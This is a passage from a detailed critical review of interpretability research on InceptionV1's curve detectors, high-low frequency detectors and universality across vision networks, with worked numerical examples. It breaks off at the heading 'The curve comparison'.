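Drawing the same number of images from each bin shows every level of activation clearly, but it greatly over-represents strong firing. To recover the real proportions, the researchers weighted each bin by how often its activations occur in ImageNet. Strong activations were then too rare to see on the plot. Most images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

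For example, suppose that among 1,000 image patches, the neuron is silent on 890, fires weakly on 100 (activation 40), and fires strongly on 10 (activation 400). A labeller finds a curve, perfect or imperfect, in 30 of the weak patches and 9 of the strong ones. If the labeller also wrongly reports a curve in 5% of the silent patches, that adds about 45 false curves, five times as many as the 9 curves found in the strong patches.

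This is why *Curve Detectors* gives no precision-recall curve, the usual way to grade a detector. Precision is the share of the detector's hits that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds. In the example, counting only strong firing as a hit gives a precision of 90%. Recall is 9 out of 84, or about 11%, but more than half of the 84 cases labelled as curves are the labeller's mistakes, so a graph of recall would mostly show the quality of the labels.

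The decision is defensible, but it leaves out a measurement that critics wanted. Gale and colleagues had complained that supposed object detectors miss many true cases and respond moderately to many wrong ones. Judging by the labels, the same seems true of 3b:379 if every image counts equally. Better labels for the images where the neuron stayed silent would have shown how much of this was error.

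The researchers offered a different measure, contribution to expected value. A neuron's expected value is its average activation, which is the sum of every possible activation multiplied by its probability:

E[*a*] = Σ *a* × P(*a*).

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one activation level. In the invented example, the silent patches contribute nothing, the weak ones contribute 0.10 × 40 = 4, and the strong ones contribute 0.01 × 400 = 4, for an average of 8. The strong patches are 1% of all patches but account for half of the neuron's output. Patches with curves contribute 30% of the weak half and 90% of the strong half, which is (1.2 + 3.6) / 8 = 60% of the total. Counting patches instead would give 39 of every 110 that activate the neuron, or 35%.

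For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They considered the measure conservative because it may understate how much the strongest activations matter. For example, InceptionV1 has a max pooling step directly after mixed3b that keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, so weak activations next to a strong one disappear.

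The figure moderately supports purity. It shows that curves are the largest part of what the neuron passes on, if imperfect curves count. But 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and the researchers did not measure how much of it was error. Some of it could come from a second function that produces only weak activations. The sampled images and attribution pictures make that less likely, since many of the unexplained cases contained faint curves, but they don't rule it out.

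### Rotated photographs

In the next experiment, the researchers rotated photographs of curves, as "Zoom In" had described, and plotted the responses of all the curve neurons in mixed3b together as a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's response had a roughly bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation, and the peaks fell at successive orientations around the circle.

This supports the claim that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but it is weaker evidence that they cover every orientation. Ten neurons would be 36 degrees apart if they were spread evenly over 360 degrees, and whether there are gaps depends on how wide each peak is and how even the actual spacing is.

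Rotation is one of the few changes researchers can make to a photograph without altering anything else. They can't easily change a curve's radius, or replace its colours while keeping the scene natural, so they had to draw their own curves to vary those properties.

### Drawn curves

The experiments with drawn curves follow earlier work on curve-detecting cells in animals. An earlier study, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, compared a network with the brain, and its published reviews mention many studies that found cells in visual areas V2 and V4 that are sensitive to curved borders.

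Cammarata and colleagues wrote a program that draws curves with a chosen orientation and curvature, ran the drawings through InceptionV1 and plotted each neuron's responses as a heatmap. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves with an orientation and curvature similar to those in its optimized image. Some responses reached 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average activation on the dataset.

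A value like that would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but neuron activations have a much longer tail. If a neuron is silent at 89% of positions and its positive activations are exactly exponential, about two positions in a million would reach 24 standard deviations. On that rough model, a plain drawing excites the neuron about as much as a very rare patch of a photograph does, although the drawing contains no clock, wheel or texture. This is strong evidence that a curve is enough to make the neuron fire, which supports both causality and generality.

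The bright area of the heatmap formed a triangle because the neurons responded to a wider range of orientations when the curves were tighter. A stretch of curve 60 pixels long turns through about 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 57 degrees if its radius is 60, and 115 degrees if its radius is 30. The range of orientations in a curve therefore grows as it tightens, from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle, so a tighter curve is more likely to contain the orientation a neuron prefers.

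The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii. The researchers also varied the drawings' colour and whether the shapes were filled, and these changes made little difference, as the photographs had suggested. They considered these experiments their most compelling evidence for generality, and the experiments are good evidence because they vary one property at a time.

The triangles in the heatmaps also had wispy edges and streaks, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature, barely visible to a person, moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve Detectors" describes the neurons as "fragile and non-robust" and says the problem affects other families of neurons, beginning with the edge detectors in the second layer. The experiment varied only orientation and curvature, and the paper suggests that changes to individual pixels could have a much worse effect.

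This qualifies the generality claim. A curve neuron responds to most curves near its preferred orientation, but a curve can fail to excite it strongly for reasons that have nothing to do with curves as people understand them. This is also consistent with the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use patterns invisible to humans. Nobody had tested the curve neurons against deliberately misleading pixel changes, although the researchers thought early layers would be a good place to try, because the whole circuit can be traced back to the image.

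The team also used attribution to the neurons to extract curves from photographs. In an early prototype, they optimized splines, which are smooth mathematical curves, until they traced the curves in an image. By finding groups of neurons that respond to butterflies, they could trace only the butterflies. The neurons' information about curves is therefore usable outside the network's own task, which is modest support for generality. The team did not compare the method in detail with existing curve-tracing programs, which they thought would probably do better.

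### Straight edges and angles

Curve neurons respond somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. Some response is unsurprising, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. But the neurons might respond to any shape that runs in roughly the right direction, with curves being only the most common example.

Cammarata and colleagues could not draw every possible shape, so they chose angles as a test case. An angle has straight sides, but its outline can resemble a curve. They varied the angles much as they had varied the curves. Each heatmap showed two bright lines, one for each side of the angle, where that side lined up with the edge of the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bright lines met, at the angle that most resembled the curve.

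They then drew a series of shapes that change gradually from an angle to a smooth arc. With each step towards the arc, the strongest response increased, and the space between the two bright lines filled in until it formed the triangle seen with curves.

The experiment makes the rival explanation much less plausible. If only direction mattered, rounding off the corner would not keep raising the response. The experiment also shows that angles and edges make the neuron fire, though more weakly than curves do. "Curve Detectors" treated these weaker responses as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves and so did not count them against purity. That is reasonable if one mechanism produces both responses, but it makes the purity claim depend on an account of the mechanism, which was promised for the next article.

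### Neighbouring layers and the gaps in the family

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and mixed3b is the third. The researchers compared these neurons using a radial tuning curve, which plots a neuron's response around a circle. The direction from the centre shows the orientation of the stimulus, and the distance shows the strength of the response.

In the earliest of the four layers, conv2d2, the curve neurons also had weak secondary responses, called echoes, to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. An upward-bulging arc and a downward-bulging one run in the same direction at their midpoints, so a crude detector could easily confuse them. The curve neurons in mixed3a still had echoes, but those in mixed3b had none, which is further evidence that the mixed3b neurons are pure, at least with respect to drawn curves.

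Drawings alone would have led to the wrong label for neuron 4a:406 in the fourth layer, mixed4a. In drawings, it looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so *Curve Detectors* says it is better called a detector of tilted circles. The paper also acknowledges that deciding where curves stop and cups begin involves some judgement, and that interpretation at this depth can be subjective.

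The radial plot for mixed3b had two large gaps at the top, where none of the ten neurons responded well, and smaller gaps at the bottom. These gaps are a problem for the claim in *Curve Detectors* that the family of neurons covers all orientations. Part of the explanation is that the layer also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps.

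This preserves the family claim but weakens the connection with purity. The activation of a neuron with two preferred orientations isn't enough to identify which one is present, so later layers would have to use other neurons to tell them apart. The evidence therefore supports a family of ten clean detectors that cover most orientations, with the rest covered less cleanly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found combinations of neurons that respond to single orientations in several of these gaps.

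## January 2021: reading the curve algorithm from the weights and rebuilding it

The claim that the curve neurons have no second function depended on an explanation of how they work, which the June article did not give. *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, traced how the weights build the neurons. It also presented a substitute network for the whole circuit. Olah set the network's weights by hand, and Cammarata then expanded it.

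### A long curve made of short ones

The circuit runs through InceptionV1's first five convolutional layers. Neurons near the input respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these edges into rough lines, then into clean lines and short curves, and mixed3b combines these into the full curve detectors. Each step follows much the same rule, in which a neuron for a longer shape has positive weights from neurons for shorter shapes at the positions where those shapes would lie along it.

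"Zoom In" had illustrated the last step with one pair of neurons, an early curve detector and a full curve detector with the same orientation. Gorton notes that most of the curve neurons are in the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b. In that branch, 25 weights connect such a pair, one for each position in a patch of the early detector's output. Neighbouring positions are eight pixels apart in the input image. When Olah and colleagues displayed the 25 weights as a small image, the positive values formed a curve like the one the full detector detects, with small negative values or zeros around it.

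The weights have this shape because any short piece of a large arc is a short arc with a similar orientation. The early detector therefore fires at several places along the large arc, and the later neuron adds up the results. If the two neurons' orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the arc.

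### A toy curve neuron

A small example shows how these weights work together. Take an invented neuron for arcs that bulge upwards, like a rainbow. It has two inputs: U, which detects short arcs bulging upwards, and D, which detects short arcs bulging downwards. The weights from U trace a rainbow on the 5 by 5 patch:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
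| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights from D are −1 at the same five positions and 0 elsewhere, and the bias is −0.5. Now suppose the inputs behave as follows:

- On a matching arc, an input has an output of 1.0 at the three middle positions and 0.6 at the two ends, where the arc tilts.
- On an upside-down arc, an input gives an echo of 0.2 at the three middle positions.
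- On a straight stretch, U and D both give 0.3, because a straight line bulges neither way.
- At a corner pointing upwards, U gives 0.8 and D gives nothing.

The upside-down arc and the straight line each pass through only the three middle positions. The angle has its corner at the top of the rainbow, and its straight sides cross the other four positions.

| Drawing | Contribution of U | Contribution of D | Sum with bias | Output | Output if D's weights are 0 |
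|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arc | +4.2 | −0.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Angle resembling the arc | +2.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | +0.9 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Upside-down arc | +0.6 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The neuron has no weights for angles, but it fires weakly at the angle because the angle's outline runs through the same positions as the arc and partly excites the same input. *Curve Detectors* needed this kind of explanation to call the weak responses a natural extension of curve detection. The toy's responses follow the same order as those to the June photographs, with matching curves at the top, straight lines near zero and opposing curves at the bottom.

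The last column shows that without inhibition, the neuron would also fire for straight lines and, faintly, for upside-down arcs. In the real network, the early curve detectors in mixed3a respond faintly to upside-down arcs, and the ones in mixed3b do not. The negative weights from opposite orientations are a likely reason for this difference.

### The same pattern, rotated

A neuron for arcs that bulge to the right uses the same grid turned a quarter-turn clockwise, so that the 1s lie in column 4 and at the ends of column 3. Detectors of right-bulging and left-bulging arcs replace U and D, respectively. Every number in the second table stays the same for the rotated drawings.

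Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called it equivariance when rotating the picture has the same effect as reordering the neurons. They displayed the weights between four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. The weights were excitatory between detectors with the same orientation and inhibitory between the others, and the curve formed by the weights rotated with the detectors' orientation.

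Nothing in InceptionV1's design requires this symmetry. Training adjusts each neuron's weights separately, so a pattern that recurs, rotated, across several neurons is unlikely to be accidental or imagined by the viewer. But Olah and colleagues acknowledged choosing these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing. The full set of ten curve detectors in mixed3b is less evenly spaced, as the gaps in their radial tuning curve showed, and the diagram does not show how clean the other detectors' weights are.

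### Lines, colours and combing

The article on equivariance also describes how line detectors, which come earlier in the circuit, use colour. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that respond to a change of colour across the line, whatever the two hues are, and negative weights from neurons that respond to a change of colour along it. A neuron built from such detectors should prefer some contrast between the two sides of a curve, whichever colours provide it. That fits the opposite colours in the optimized images and helps explain why recolouring the drawn curves had little effect.

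The curve detectors' tolerance for different radii may begin in conv2d2, the third convolutional layer. According to *Curve Detectors*, some neurons there respond to several nested curves of increasing radius, and the group believed these neurons help make later curve detectors less sensitive to radius. Other neurons in that layer, which the group called combed edges, respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it. Later curve detectors also take input from these neurons, and those connections are one source of the combing effect.

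"Curve Circuits" also suggested a possible use for combing in the circuit. A curve detector has to ignore repeating textures such as stripes, and it seems to do so partly through weak negative weights for lines that run parallel to the curve. A positive weight from neurons that respond to perpendicular lines could serve the same purpose, because stripes parallel to the curve would switch those neurons off. This penalty would have a limit. If perpendicular lines normally add 0.5 to the sum, stripes can remove at most that 0.5, whereas a direct negative weight subtracts more as the stripes get stronger.

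### What the expanded weights leave out

No single stored weight in InceptionV1 connects an early curve detector to a late one. The bottleneck, the step that reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, comes in between. The 25-number grids come from multiplying its weights by the 5 by 5 weights that follow. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, called the result expanded weights. For position *p* in the patch and input channel *c*,

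E(*p*, *c*) = Σ V(*p*, *k*) × W(*k*, *c*), summed over the 32 bottleneck channels *k*,

where W(*k*, *c*) is the weight from input channel *c* to bottleneck channel *k*, and V(*p*, *k*) is the weight from that bottleneck channel, at position *p*, to the curve neuron. Each curve neuron has 25 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights, derived from its own 800 weights and the 8,192 weights of the bottleneck that it shares with the rest of the branch. Voss and colleagues preferred to skip the bottleneck because its channels compress so much information that they are often polysemantic.

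The formula leaves out the ReLU that the network applies to each bottleneck channel. Suppose one of these channels has a weight of +1 from an early curve detector, −1 from a detector of opposite curves, and +1 to the curve neuron. The expanded weights are then +1 and −1. If the two detectors output 1.0 and 3.0, the expanded weights predict a contribution of −2.0. In the network, the ReLU sets the channel's sum of −2.0 to 0, so the contribution is 0. The opposite curve cancels the support from the matching one but does not inhibit the curve neuron any further. Inhibition can go beyond cancellation only through a bottleneck channel with a negative weight to the curve neuron, and the expanded weights do not show which kind of channel the inhibition passes through.

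The thread's articles treated the bottleneck ReLU inconsistently. *Zoom In* acknowledged that multiplying out the weights "technically does ignore one ReLU". Three months later, *Curve Detectors* stated that the pre-activation of the mixed3b curve neurons is a linear function of mixed3a, and used this to justify its attribution pictures. The pre-activation is linear in the 32 bottleneck channels but not in the 256 channels of mixed3a. An attribution therefore gives the exact effect of removing an input only if the bottleneck channels involved are active and stay active after the removal. The article does not estimate the resulting error for 3b:379. The pictures probably still highlight the right part of the photograph, since the strong inputs lie along visible curves.

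Other articles in the thread were more cautious. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which skips whole layers in the same way, describes the method as "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", although it gives a reasonable idea of what would happen if the skipped neurons fired. Voss and colleagues showed that it fails for neuron 3b:345, which detects boundaries between fine and smooth patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on. The weights for the two cases cancel when multiplied out, so fine patterns two layers back appear to have no effect on the neuron, even though they can strongly excite or inhibit it. The curve grids skip only one ReLU within a layer and do not involve this kind of cancellation, so they are probably less misleading.

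A second limitation is that the many small weights may matter, and Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much. Suppose 50 of the 6,400 weights are 0.5, the other 6,350 are 0.01 in size, and every input is 1. The large weights add 25. The small ones typically add or subtract less than 1 if their signs are random, but they add or subtract 63.5 if they all have the same sign. Someone who looked only at the largest weights couldn't tell these two cases apart.

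### Building the circuit by hand

To answer such doubts, the group tested whether the algorithm they had described would run. Olah chose weights for the curve circuit without training and without consulting the trained network's weights, much as programmers write a clean-room reimplementation from a description of a program without copying its code. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the weights as set manually in a blank network.

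The substitute has around 50,000 weights. A small Python program can fill them in because of symmetry. One rule for placing positive and negative weights can generate the weights for any member of a family, given its angle.

*Curve Circuits* concludes that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. According to Rabiza, the group also compared the two sets of neurons using feature visualization. Neither the article's summary nor Olah's slides quantify the match, for example with a correlation between the responses of each natural neuron and its artificial counterpart, so the claim is that the plots look alike.

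The artificial detectors do not handle changes in colour and texture as well as the natural ones do. The description that Olah turned into weights therefore covers how the network assembles the shape of a curve better than how it disregards colour and texture.

### What a working copy proves

The rebuild confirmed that the proposed procedure is sufficient to detect curves. A description in words can omit a necessary step without anyone noticing, such as a way to stop a detector from responding to straight lines, but a program with that omission would give visibly wrong responses. The result also counts against the worry that the group had imposed an appealing but wrong explanation on the weights, because such an explanation would probably not have produced working curve detectors.

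The natural neurons could still work mainly in another way. Someone who had never seen the network could write a curve detector from knowledge of geometry, and its plots would also resemble the natural ones. Almost any curve detector should produce the triangle in the heatmaps, because the triangle follows from the geometry of arcs. A match on details that geometry does not require, such as the wispy streaks, would be much better evidence that the two networks detect curves in the same way.

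Drawn curves test only whether the two networks respond alike to curves. If 3b:379 also responded weakly to some kind of fur, which the unexplained 45% of its expected value leaves possible, the artificial neuron could match it on every drawn curve and still lack that response. Comparing the two on random photographs would test this, but differences would be hard to interpret because the networks treat texture differently.

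Rabiza, a philosopher of science, places the curve study in a tradition that explains a system by finding its parts and showing how they are organized. Researchers in that tradition first break the system down and assign a function to each part. They may then recompose the parts into a working model. This step builds on the causal roles already assigned to the parts, so a working model can support those assignments but can't replace a test of them in the original system.

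### What the group edited, and what it measured

Such a test means changing InceptionV1 itself and observing the result. The thread and Olah's slides describe several changes of this kind, but most were plans:

| Change | Status | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 | Done, shown in Olah's slides | Animals facing right were misclassified. The slides give no counts |
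| Editing the weights of the circuit for dog heads | Planned in "Zoom In" | None |
| Editing the curve circuit to remove the combing effect | Suggested in *Curve Detectors* | None |
| Replacing the curve circuit with hand-set weights in a separate network | Done, shown in *Curve Circuits* | Activations on drawn curves |

Only the first entry reports an effect on classification, and it concerns animals rather than curves. It gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many right-facing animals the network got wrong, or whether it also did worse on left-facing ones. "Curve Detectors" mentions using circuit editing to ablate parts of a neuron's behaviour and lists it among the techniques that came out of the project, but reports no result. "Zoom In", "Curve Detectors" and the slides give no figure for how much worse InceptionV1 classifies images without its curve neurons. "Curve Circuits" compares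 activations, so its comparison can't provide that figure either.

A test using the expanded weights would have taken less work and needed no classification. In the toy neuron, setting the weights from D to zero brings back the response to upside-down arcs. If the group's reading is right, setting the weights from opposite orientations to zero in mixed3b should bring back the echoes seen in mixed3a, and the existing program for drawing curves could measure them. If the echoes did not return, then either they disappear for another reason or the skipped ReLU makes the weights misleading.

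*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) instead starts from the network's own weights. It removes weights from a trained network while preserving one feature's responses, so the weights that remain are enough to produce them. For a neuron that responds to parts of circles (4:53 in the paper's numbering of its convolutional layers), the method kept different weights for arcs at different rotations, but the same weights for arcs of one rotation at different sizes. To check that the method does not find separate circuits everywhere, the researchers also split images of terriers and metal cylinders at random into two halves, and both halves led to the same weights.

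The pruned circuit has an advantage over the hand-built one because it consists of weights that training produced. As with the hand-built circuit, though, the weights that suffice may not be the only ones at work, because the removed weights might have done the same job. The result does support the general picture in which separate weights handle each orientation. Applying the same procedure to 3b:379 could show whether the tangent curves alone can reproduce its responses to photographs, or whether it also needs the small weights that nobody has examined.

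## 2020–2021: the thread's own evidence that other networks learn the same features

Everything the group had learned about 3b:379 and its neighbours came from one network, trained once. Universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits, would make that knowledge useful elsewhere. Olah and colleagues thought this claim was less bold than it sounds. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs learns Gabor filters, which have a small striped pattern and respond to edges at one angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, different networks might well learn the same ones and connect them in the same way.

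In March 2020, *Zoom In* supported the claim that other networks learn the same features mainly with pictures. It shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 (a plain stack of 19 layers) and ResNetV2-50 (a 50-layer network with shortcuts that let information skip layers). Olah and colleagues also reported seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 scene photographs, and repeatedly in plain networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They called all of this anecdotal and said they had not yet done enough work comparing networks to give confident answers.

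### A stricter test

Earlier researchers had found that separately trained networks develop neurons whose activations are highly correlated. Olah and colleagues did not think this settled whether the networks learn the same features. One network might have a neuron that detects fur texture and another a neuron that detects dog bodies, and the two would fire on many of the same photographs because most dogs are furry. A sceptic could also accept the correlation while doubting that neurons have meanings at all.

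They therefore wrote that better evidence would come from characterizing several features carefully, then showing that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. Extending the claim to circuits would require finding the matching features over several layers in each model and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

Comparing weights helps because detectors for different features usually need different inputs, even when their activations are correlated. A fur detector can work from fine texture alone, while a dog-body detector needs something like legs and a head in a plausible arrangement. If two neurons have the same inputs in the same arrangement, and those inputs have also been matched, the neurons can't differ much in what they detect.

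### The feature nobody expected

Curves are also an awkward test of universality because researchers looking through an unfamiliar network expect to see them. Anyone could guess that a vision system would detect curves, and neuroscientists had already found curve-sensitive cells in animals. This expectation is less of a problem for high-low frequency detectors. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues described fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before the best-studied curve detectors, and said they would not have predicted them. Olah and colleagues had mentioned that some neuroscientists considered these neurons a candidate for a feature found first in artificial networks and then in brains, an idea that later experimenters took up.

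"Frequency" here means how quickly brightness or colour changes across the picture. Gravel has high spatial frequency and a clear sky has low.

Schubert and colleagues used three methods from the curve study to check that the neurons respond to a change of frequency in one direction. The optimized images for all fifteen neurons had fine detail on one side and smooth colour on the other. For 3a:136 they also optimized a diverse set of images, all of which showed this contrast. Other patterns formed along the boundary, which they attributed to parts of the image that barely affect the neuron.

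The photographs that most strongly activated 3a:136 often showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. These last cases matter most because the frequency changes without a boundary between objects, so a pure boundary detector should not respond to them.

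For the third method, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the arrangement and separately varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

This is good evidence about strong responses, but it is weaker than the evidence for 3b:379. The photographs came only from the top of the activation range, and the article reports no blind sorting of images from the rest of the range, so all three methods could have missed a weak second trigger.

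### Splitting the weights in two

The weights provided a way to check this reading. A high-low frequency detector's direction could come from rough directional detectors in the previous layer, conv2d2, which mixed3a only refines. Or conv2d2 might contain neurons for fine and smooth texture that have no direction, and the weights might create one by placing the two kinds on opposite sides.

Most of the conv2d2 inputs to neuron 3a:110 fell into two groups. One excited the neuron from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other did the reverse. Every detector in the family had the same two groups, in a different spatial arrangement each time, which favours the second explanation.

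To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Write E(*n*, *p*, *c*) for the expanded weight to detector *n*, at position *p*, from input channel *c*. With two patterns, the approximation is

E(*n*, *p*, *c*) ≈ A(*n*, *p*) × H(*c*) + B(*n*, *p*) × L(*c*).

H and L are lists of nonnegative strengths, one for each input channel, and all the detectors share them. A and B map where each list excites or inhibits the detector, so their entries may be positive or negative. The procedure fits the lists and maps so that their products are as close as possible to the real weights.

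Take an invented detector with two positions and four inputs:

| Position | Fine stripes | Fine dots | Soft gradient | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Right | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

The factorization gives H = (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) and L = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3). Map A is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and map B is the opposite. A detector facing the other way would use the same H and L but swap the signs in both maps, so the whole family can share one pair of lists.

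If negative entries were allowed, the single list (0.8, 0.4, −0.6, −0.3) would be enough here, multiplied by +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Because they aren't allowed, the list splits into two factors. Any family whose inputs act in opposite directions would also produce two factors, so the discovery is what each list contains.

In InceptionV1, Schubert and colleagues treated each factor as a direction in conv2d2 and optimized an image for it. One image showed a generic fine pattern and the other a generic smooth pattern. They then tested the factors on single-frequency textures drawn at many angles. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the angle had little effect on either. Factoring the connections from conv2d1, one layer further back, also gave a fine and a smooth factor.

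Schubert and colleagues reported two complications. First, the weights from neuron 181 of conv2d2 to 3a:70 fit the role of an ordinary fine-texture input, although the neuron already responds to a contrast between textures in one direction and might have been expected to contribute that direction. Second, InceptionV1 passes its channels through a bottleneck before mixed3a, so the expanded weights are already a product of a channel part and a spatial part. This design may have made the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would, so they also looked at networks without such a bottleneck.

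"High-Low Frequency Detectors" also traces how later neurons use the detectors. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, eight help to detect boundaries, and many of the later neurons ignore which side has the high-frequency pattern. Some have negative weights from the detectors, so a lack of activation is evidence that an object continues without a break. The article covers how the detectors behave, how they are built and how they are used in InceptionV1, much as the group's work on curve detectors did, but it doesn't include a hand-built substitute.

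### Matches in other networks

Schubert and colleagues went on to other networks and paired the detectors they found with the most similar InceptionV1 neuron. All of the matches were single neurons, not mixtures assembled to resemble the original. They then repeated the factorization:

| Network | Matching neurons | Depth in the network | Fine and smooth factors | Tuning on drawn patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
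| InceptionV1 | Fifteen in mixed3a | 33% | Found | Measured |
| AlexNet | Shown | 29% | Found | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | Shown | 29% | Found | Not reported |
| InceptionV4 | Shown | 33% | Not reported | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Not shown | Not reported | Found | Not reported |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Candidates for three directions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

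Schubert and colleagues report that each network had its own family of detectors covering the full circle of orientations, and they conclude that these detectors "seem to be the rule". The factors are the best part of this evidence, because a chance resemblance between two pictures would not produce the same arrangement of weights. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have very different designs, but the detectors in both take a fine-texture input on one side and a smooth one on the other, and the two maps are nearly mirror images.

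The paired neurons are weaker evidence, because the article does not explain how the researchers measured similarity, how many neurons they searched, or how many InceptionV1 detectors had no counterpart. Searching a whole layer for the best match will nearly always turn up something similar. If one neuron in a hundred resembles a given target by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match in a layer of 300 neurons is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A full family of rotated copies is much less likely to arise by accident, but the article gives no count to support its claim of a full family. A useful baseline would have been the best matches for InceptionV1 neurons that nobody could explain. If those matches were also convincing, the pairs would be little evidence that the networks learn the same features.

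The agreement in depth is also less precise than "between 29% and 33%" suggests. Depth here is the layer's index divided by the number of layers. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving by one layer changes its figure by more than ten percentage points, and its 29% locates the detectors only roughly. The match holds for the small high-low frequency detectors, but the group had also found larger ones in mixed4a, a later layer of InceptionV1. The article does not say whether the search in other networks covered every layer or only the likely ones.

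Universality is supposed to hold across tasks as well as designs, and the Places result bears on tasks because networks trained on Places classify scenes instead of objects. Schubert and colleagues found only "candidate" detectors there, facing down-up, left-right and up-down, and did not report a full family or a factorization. Places, like ImageNet, is a collection of photographs, and every lens leaves some things out of focus, so detecting where sharp detail gives way to blur is useful for the same reason in both datasets. Schubert and colleagues accepted that a synthetic dataset might produce no such detectors.

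The study goes about halfway toward meeting the stricter test. It characterizes the feature thoroughly in one network and identifies it in the others largely by appearance. It uses only InceptionV1 for the drawings that separate frequency contrast from other boundary cues and for the tuning curves that confirm what the two factors respond to. The test requires matching features over several layers, but the study shows matching weights for only one step, from the texture inputs to the detector, and follows the detectors into later layers only in InceptionV1. The comparison omits VGG19, one of the four networks pictured in March.

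### Training new networks to see what recurs

All of those networks already existed, but other articles in the thread describe experiments on newly trained ones. Training a new network allows a researcher to change one thing and observe the result.

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues built a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network was untuned, and its accuracy was "abysmal". Its layer corresponding to mixed3b still contained families resembling InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, which they counted as a successful prediction. The rotated copies are not evidence, since the design forces them, but it does not dictate that one of the copied patterns should be a curve, so the curve family offers modest support. However, the network had the same training data as InceptionV1, and the researchers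 again recognized the families by their appearance.

*Branch Specialization* (2021) studies networks whose layers divide into parallel branches that exchange no information until they rejoin. AlexNet's first two layers are split this way because its designers spread the network over two processors. One branch learned black-and-white edges and the other learned colour. The same division appeared when the group retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other designs, and when they trained on the Places dataset. This is the thread's clearest evidence that features recur across repeated training, but it concerns the first layers, where few people doubted that networks learn the same features. The evidence for curves is weaker. All 30 curve-related neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b sit in one branch that holds 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, which random placement would produce less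 than once in 10²⁰ tries. The article offers only an anecdotal impression that other networks also set aside a branch for curves.

Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, contributed a comment to that article. They found it striking that specialization emerged without rules specific to each branch, since many of their colleagues would expect brain areas to need their own developmental mechanisms.

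The most controlled experiment dealt with a pattern across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) noticed that the weights in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 form horizontal stripes, so uniform that they first suspected a bug. AlexNet has no stripes, and it lacks a step the other three share, which averages each channel over the whole image just before the final classification. They guessed that the stripes preserve information about vertical position in the image, which the averaging would otherwise destroy.

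"Weight Banding" reports experiments on a small custom network and on all three large networks, retrained from scratch. Turning every training image by 90 degrees turned the stripes too, so the pattern depends on the images. Removing the averaging step eliminated the stripes from InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not from VGG19.

"Weight Banding" supports its claim about many networks much better. It states when the pattern should appear, changes the suspected causes one at a time, and names the case that did not fit. A similar experiment for high-low frequency detectors would train a network on photographs with everything in focus and check whether the detectors still form, but the thread did not include one. Stripes in a final layer's weights are not features, so even a perfect result would not show that two networks detect the same things.

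### The curve comparison

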